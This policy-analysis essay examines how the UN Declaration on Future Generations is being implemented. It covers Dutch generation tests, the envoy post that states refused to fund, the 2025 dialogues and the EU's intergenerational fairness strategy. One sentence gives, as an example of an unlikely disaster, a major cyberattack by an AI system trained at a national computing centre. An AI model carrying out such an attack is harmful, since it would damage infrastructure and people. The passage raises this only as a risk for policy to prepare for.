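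The generation test is essentially a grid. In *Mogelijke toepassing van de Generatietoets bij NGF-voorstellen*, the consultants Beukers and de Koning tried an early version on two proposals to the National Growth Fund, which finances research and innovation. They looked at eight themes, including income, housing, personal safety and climate, for five age groups at two points in time (within ten years, and after 20 to 30 years), which makes 80 boxes to fill in. At the later date, everyone in the youngest group, under 15, would have been born after the decision. The test therefore covers future generations as the Declaration defines them, but only the first of them.

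Beukers and de Koning concluded that the test took a disproportionate amount of time. Neither proposal contained information on personal safety, housing, climate or democracy, and no direct effects on these themes were conceivable even after the applicants supplied more information. The consultants suggested using three age groups, dropping the two points in time, and asking about safety only where a direct effect was likely.

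This last suggestion is a serious weakness for technology policy. Harm from research is often indirect, because it depends on what others later do with the results. Officials who look only for direct effects could miss the risks that paragraph 27 is about. However, two proposals are little evidence, and the government has since revised the test.

In a later example, from December 2024, *Generatietoets NPCE* (Beukers, van Dooren and Klein Haarhuis 2024) assessed government plans to make consumer goods last longer. It used nine themes and four age groups, and relied on stakeholder meetings, expert interviews and a limited literature review. Its summary is a table of symbols for positive, negative, conditional or no effect. The benefits for nature and climate, for example, depend on people changing how they shop, and much of them could disappear if people buy durable goods as often as they bought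 the old kind.

For the computing centre, such a test would give the ministry a list of likely effects on jobs, incomes and emissions, which would satisfy the part of paragraph 26 on impact assessments. It would reveal little about an unlikely disaster, such as a major cyberattack by an AI system trained at the centre, because officials would have almost no data for it. To carry out paragraph 27, the ministry would also have to consider how to prevent such an attack, pay for the staff and plans to respond to one, and work out who would bear the cost. The Policy Compass covers all of this with one open question about risks and uncertainties. It is unclear how seriously officials take the question. In *De toekomst van toekomstgerichte toetsen voor nieuw beleid*, the political scientist Pattyn (2024) wrote that the Compass is, or at least aims to be, the guide for officials preparing policy.

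Within days of the Declaration's adoption, two Dutch members of parliament asked how their government would apply it. In *Vragen van de leden Sneller (D66) en Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, dated 24 September 2024, Sneller and Bikker (2024) singled out points 37 and 39, which are the Rev.3 numbers of paragraphs 26 and 28. The interior minister replied on 9 October that ministries needed more time to agree on the answers. In the letter of June 2026, Van der Burg listed the government's tools for long-term policy and welcomed a new European strategy on fairness between generations, but did not mention the Declaration.

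### Is general wording a strength?

General wording is reasonable in a text about people who may live centuries from now. A list of the dangers governments recognised in 2024 would soon be out of date, while "new and emerging technologies" and "global shocks" can cover inventions and disasters nobody has thought of yet. General wording also made agreement easier, because governments that could not agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons could still all promise to prepare for crises. The interviewee in CIVICUS Lens expected the Declaration to gain force over decades, as human rights did.

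It is hard to say what a government would have to do to break paragraph 19 of the Declaration on Future Generations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a weak precedent for such vagueness. It was not binding either, but it named particular rights, such as freedom from torture, and states later wrote treaties with committees to monitor compliance.

The Declaration is not binding, as critics say, but I think it matters more that states' compliance can't be checked. Even a binding duty to "encourage" better statistics would be easy to meet.

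 The Sustainable Development Goals are not binding, yet they have targets and dates, so anyone can see which countries are behind.

General wording also does little to address the main reasons governments neglect long-term risks. In a paper published by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, the Dutch Council of State pointed to institutions that are not always equipped to identify future challenges, and to the tendency of voters and politicians to favour policies that benefit people alive now. A promise that covers every risk equally gives a finance minister no reason to fund protection against an unlikely disaster before something voters want this year. It is more useful to people who already want to act, such as an official who needs an argument for a pandemic budget. Sneller and Bikker used it this way, and the first reply they received was a postponement.

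## What follow-up did states agree to, and what has happened since?

In paragraph 32 of the Declaration, states take note of the proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, decide to hold one high-level meeting of the General Assembly on the subject, and ask the Secretary-General for one report to inform it. Both are due during the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028. Guterres had not appointed an envoy by August 2026.

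### How the follow-up shrank

Brandt and Wallace offered governments several follow-up options in the zero draft: an envoy, either an annual forum or a review every five years, a standing item on the Assembly's agenda, and an annual report. A standing item would have put the subject before all states every year without anyone having to request it, and an annual report would have given them something to discuss. The adopted text includes neither. The 2028 meeting is a one-time event, so states will need to make a new decision if they want any follow-up after it.

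States also weakened the language on the envoy. In Rev.2, they would have "requested" the appointment. Before the Summit, The Ecologist's *Envoy for future generations* reported that the political declaration was expected to endorse the post. States instead chose to "take note of" the proposal, a phrase the Assembly had declared neutral in decision 55/488 of 2001. The change affects the post's funding as well as its status, because UN officials can present a request from the Assembly to budget committees as an instruction that needs funding, but can hardly do that with a proposal that states have only noted.

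The first budget for the Pact shows that the Declaration required little of the UN. On 21 September 2024, the day before adoption, officials told governments that 16 paragraphs of the package would cost money: ten in the Pact, five in the Global Digital Compact and one in the Declaration. Guterres then asked for $8.474 million for 2025, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Assembly's budget advisory committee. About $5.2 million was for the Pact and $3.3 million for the Compact. None was for the Declaration, probably because its only paragraph that would cost money was about the 2028 meeting. Guterres also set up six working groups of UN bodies to carry out the Pact, including one on youth but none on future generations.

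### The envoy's appointment

The weak wording did not seem to matter at first. On 7 October 2024, 15 days after adoption, Guy Ryder told the Hamburg Sustainability Conference that Guterres would create the special envoy post, as WFM-IGP's *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations* reported. Ryder expected an appointment "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), a progress check by a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar. A month later, the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) discussed candidates and took the announcement as a sign that the UN was moving fast.

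In March 2025 Guterres told governments that he would appoint the envoy later that year, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). The UN had begun the year with a $135 million deficit and $760 million in unpaid contributions from member states. On 11 March Guterres launched UN80, a programme of reforms and cuts named after the organisation's eightieth anniversary.

Guterres nevertheless asked states to pay for the envoy. In the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), dated 28 May, he requested $1,062,800 for an Office of the Special Envoy, about 0.03 per cent of a $3.7 billion budget. The money would have created two posts, moved three others from outside funding to the regular budget, and covered travel and contracts. He listed the office under "other changes" rather than under new and expanded mandates, where he put extra money for the UN's technology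 office and for other work under the Pact. Even in his own budget, then, he did not treat paragraph 32 as an instruction from states to create the post.

States refused to fund the envoy post in June. Adam Day, in the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, wrote that "the Member State–led budgetary committee" had rejected the post, but did not name the committee or give its reasons. Two bodies review the Secretary-General's budget before the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, in which every state has a seat, negotiates the final figures. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, made up of governments, reviews the plans. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, made up of experts serving in a personal capacity, reviews posts and money. Day's description better fits the Committee for Programme and Coordination,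 but a decision about a post would normally start with the Advisory Committee.

The reasons also have to be inferred. In its December 2024 report, the Advisory Committee recommended against 15 of the 22 new posts Guterres wanted for conflict prevention, and against all ten new posts in the technology office. It argued that existing staff could do much of the work, and that the UN should first check where the technology office would overlap with other bodies. Both arguments apply easily to an envoy for future generations. In the Committee for Programme and Coordination, Russia objected on political grounds. It dissociated itself from one UN programme plan's references to implementing the Pact and its annexes, and insisted that such work happen only when interested states request it, according to a committee report (United Nations, 2025). Russia did not mention the envoy in that statement,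 but its position was much less supportive than in October 2024, when it offered to work on the whole Declaration.

In May, Guterres asked for 13,809 posts across the UN Secretariat. Under UN80 he lowered this to 11,594, in a revised budget of $3,238.2 million, according to the United Nations. Day wrote in October that the proposed budget no longer included the envoy. Tilbury wrote only that the post was absent from the proposed budget for 2026, which is true of the revised version but not of the first. In late December the Assembly approved a $3.45 billion budget that largely reflected Guterres's plan to cut almost 19 per cent of posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

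The United Nations progress tracker lists the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals as complete and ready "for consideration when relevant". It lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the reforms and the UN's finances, pending further decisions by member states.

### Does the UN need an envoy?

Supporters wanted someone to keep attention on future generations between summits. During the negotiation, the Blavatnik School of Government (2024) at Oxford proposed an envoy who would promote the Declaration's principles among all states, help governments learn from each other, and bring together the national and local institutions that already represent future generations. The tasks are modest, and no other senior UN official has them as a main job.

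Day went further, arguing that an envoy could rescue the UN80 reform. The reform was driven by the need to cut about 20 per cent of the budget, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding, and it gave states little to unite behind. An envoy could instead start by asking what kind of organisation would best deal with the largest risks to humanity over several generations. Day also thought an envoy could help states decide which of the UN's thousands of tasks to keep. Cutting disaster response, for example, saves money this year but may cost far more after the next earthquake. An envoy could promote assessments that show such costs, and could speak for small countries and young people, who had little say in the reform.

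This case depends on an office with five staff doing a great deal. Governments decide which tasks the UN keeps, and a better assessment would not remove the reasons they disagree about disaster response or human rights. Day conceded that an envoy could not make states more ambitious or directly influence the budget talks. The argument about hidden future costs is stronger, but it supports the assessments more than the envoy, since the Secretary-General could assign them to existing staff.

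The School of International Futures (SOIF) tried to remove the objection about cost. Its open letter for the Declaration's anniversary, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, called for an envoy's appointment that year, "funded with philanthropic support". According to the letter, the envoy's terms of reference are to support states in applying the Declaration, connect it with other negotiations, and help the UN system act on it. The first signatories included Jane Davidson, who as a minister proposed the Welsh law on future generations, Wales's first and current commissioners, a Kenyan senator and Tilbury. In *Why a UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, SOIF said that philanthropic money for the post already existed.

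The envoy on technology is a good precedent for this. Guterres announced in 2018 that he intended to appoint one, and filled the post in 2021. Between then and November 2024, the envoy's office received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions, including $1.8 million from the European Union and $1.5 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. That is somewhat more per year than the office for future generations would have cost, so a lack of regular budget money need not have stopped Guterres.

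But the same precedent gives sceptical governments a reason to refuse. In late 2024 Guterres asked states to take over the cost of six of the technology office's posts, including that of its head, and the Advisory Committee agreed. A government that accepts a donor-funded envoy now can expect to be asked to pay for the post in a few years. States had at least asked for the technology office in the Compact. Donor funding could also compromise the envoy's independence, because foundations would pay the envoy's salary and future generations cannot object if the donors' priorities differ from their own.

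Both Day and the SOIF letter overstate what states agreed to. Day wrote that the UN had "already agreed on a role", and the letter asked states to help Guterres fulfil "the vision of paragraph 32(a)". States had only noted his proposal for an envoy. Since the 2023 consultations, some states had doubted that the envoy's mandate was clear enough. A new office is also hard to justify while the UN is cutting thousands of posts, even if outsiders pay for it at first.

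Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and the decision on an envoy will pass to his successor. The new Secretary-General can drop the idea without breaking any promise that states made, because the proposal was Guterres's. Candidates for the job had to provide a vision statement and take part in public dialogues, under the procedure in the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. It is unclear whether the next Secretary-General wants an envoy. Other causes will also compete for attention. In BusinessGreen's *The next UN chief must put climate action at the heart* (2026), published on 3 December, four experts wanted the new Secretary-General to turn rhetoric on climate and nature into more specific action.

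### What Jamaica and the Netherlands have done since 2024

The two missions kept working together after their mandate as co-facilitators ended. With Kenya's mission and SOIF, they ran a series of dialogues in 2025 on how to put the Declaration into practice. Each dialogue linked the Declaration to something diplomats were already negotiating or reviewing.

The third dialogue took place at Jamaica's mission on 25 June, to prepare for the World Social Summit in Doha that November. Wallace and Kenya's deputy ambassador opened it. According to SOIF's *The DFG and the World Social Summit* (2025), a Kenyan senator described a proposal to reserve at least 10 per cent of national spending for the long-term development of young people. Tessa Roseboom, a Dutch scientist, described a programme in the Netherlands that supports expectant parents, on the grounds that harm in early life can carry over to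 later generations. Participants wanted the summit's political declaration to include the principles of the Declaration on Future Generations.

Gregoire-van Haaren opened the fourth dialogue, on the Sustainable Development Goals, at the Dutch mission on 17 July, and Wallace closed it. Malta's representative said that the highest official in each ministry is responsible for coordinating sustainable development, and that ministries check every year whether their budget measures contribute to it. In South Sudan, UN Development Programme staff were training senior officials to plan for 2040. SOIF's *The DFG and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) acknowledges that many strategies around the world lack the money, skills or institutional commitment to carry them out. The next day, the Dutch mission hosted a fifth dialogue, SOIF's *The DFG and the UN80 Initiative* (2025), about a month after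 states refused to pay for the envoy.

These meetings reached few governments. SOIF listed missions from 15 states at the June dialogue. At the July dialogue on the Sustainable Development Goals, it listed missions from 20 states, the EU's mission and the government of Malta. Eight states were on both lists, so 28 of the UN's 193 members were on at least one. France and the United Kingdom were the only permanent members of the Security Council on either list. The dialogues let interested governments compare methods but could do little to persuade those that doubted the Declaration.

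Jamaica and the Netherlands have also convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal coalition of states that promotes a subject, with no formal powers or budget of its own. Participants in the June 2025 dialogue were already citing the group as a way for countries to champion the Declaration. In August 2026, Tilbury described it as a coalition pushing for implementation, but did not give its members, founding date or results. The group may be doing useful work in private, as such groups often do, but there is little public evidence of its influence so far.

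Jamaica had a more powerful role in UN80. With New Zealand, it co-chaired the Assembly's informal working group on mandates, the tasks that states give the UN. New Zealand's ambassador, Carolyn Schwalger, was one co-chair, according to a UN meeting transcript. Wallace was Jamaica's ambassador throughout and so was probably the other, although Tilbury named only the two countries. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution on 31 March 2026.

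The resolution affects how states might return to the question of the envoy, which it did not settle. Under the text that Dodds (2026) published in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*, any government that proposes a new mandate must supply a short note on the mandate's purpose, expected impact, likely cost and timetable, and on existing mandates in the same area. A government that wanted a proper mandate for the envoy could take much of this from the existing terms of reference and budget proposals. It would also have to show why the UN's present staff could not do the job.

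### Work inside the UN

Because there is no envoy, the Secretary-General's Executive Office is responsible for spreading the Declaration through the UN. It is supposed to set up the network of staff focal points planned under paragraph 31. Officials planned the first meeting for the first quarter of 2026. In August Tilbury still called the network "incoming", which suggests it was late or had barely started. An older group, the UN Futures Lab Network, already trains staff in foresight and could take on much of the work.

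Tilbury argued that these less visible steps may matter as much as an envoy, because institutions change when particular people are responsible for a task and do it routinely. This is plausible, since a focal point in the UN's food agency can comment on a draft programme in a way that a single envoy in New York cannot. But focal points usually have other jobs, and an extra duty without extra time is easy to neglect during cuts.

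The President of the General Assembly convened an informal meeting on 14 July 2026 to take stock of progress on the Pact. According to Tilbury, the meeting reaffirmed the path to the 2028 review. That review will include a meeting of heads of state and government on the whole Pact, due at the beginning of the 83rd session, and a separate plenary on the Declaration, also due in 2028. The timing may bring more leaders to the plenary, but it may also make the Declaration a minor item beside arguments about finance, security and UN reform.

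### The European Commission's strategy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, is responsible for it. The strategy has three parts, according to Tilbury:

- Fair policymaking covers foresight, impact assessments and a "Youth Check" of major proposals, which will become part of the Commission's standard rules for preparing laws.
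- Fair opportunities covers education, jobs, housing and health, and also the way inheritance and its taxation pass advantages from one generation to the next.
- Fair places is about differences between thriving cities and declining regions.

The Commission also promised to finish an index of fairness between generations and to publish a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN review. Tilbury wrote that the EU had turned the Declaration into a strategy, a named commissioner and a means of accountability within 18 months, and contrasted this speed with the lack of progress on the envoy.

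The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN. The Commission has its own staff and can propose laws, while Guterres needed money from 193 governments during a financial crisis. The Declaration also deserves less credit than Tilbury gave it, since the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a commissioner for intergenerational fairness in July 2024, two months before the Assembly adopted the text. Much of the strategy is about people who are already alive. Checking how a law affects today's 20-year-olds is useful, but the Declaration's definition of future generations doesn't include them. The foresight work and the index could also cover people not yet born, if the Commission looks far enough ahead.
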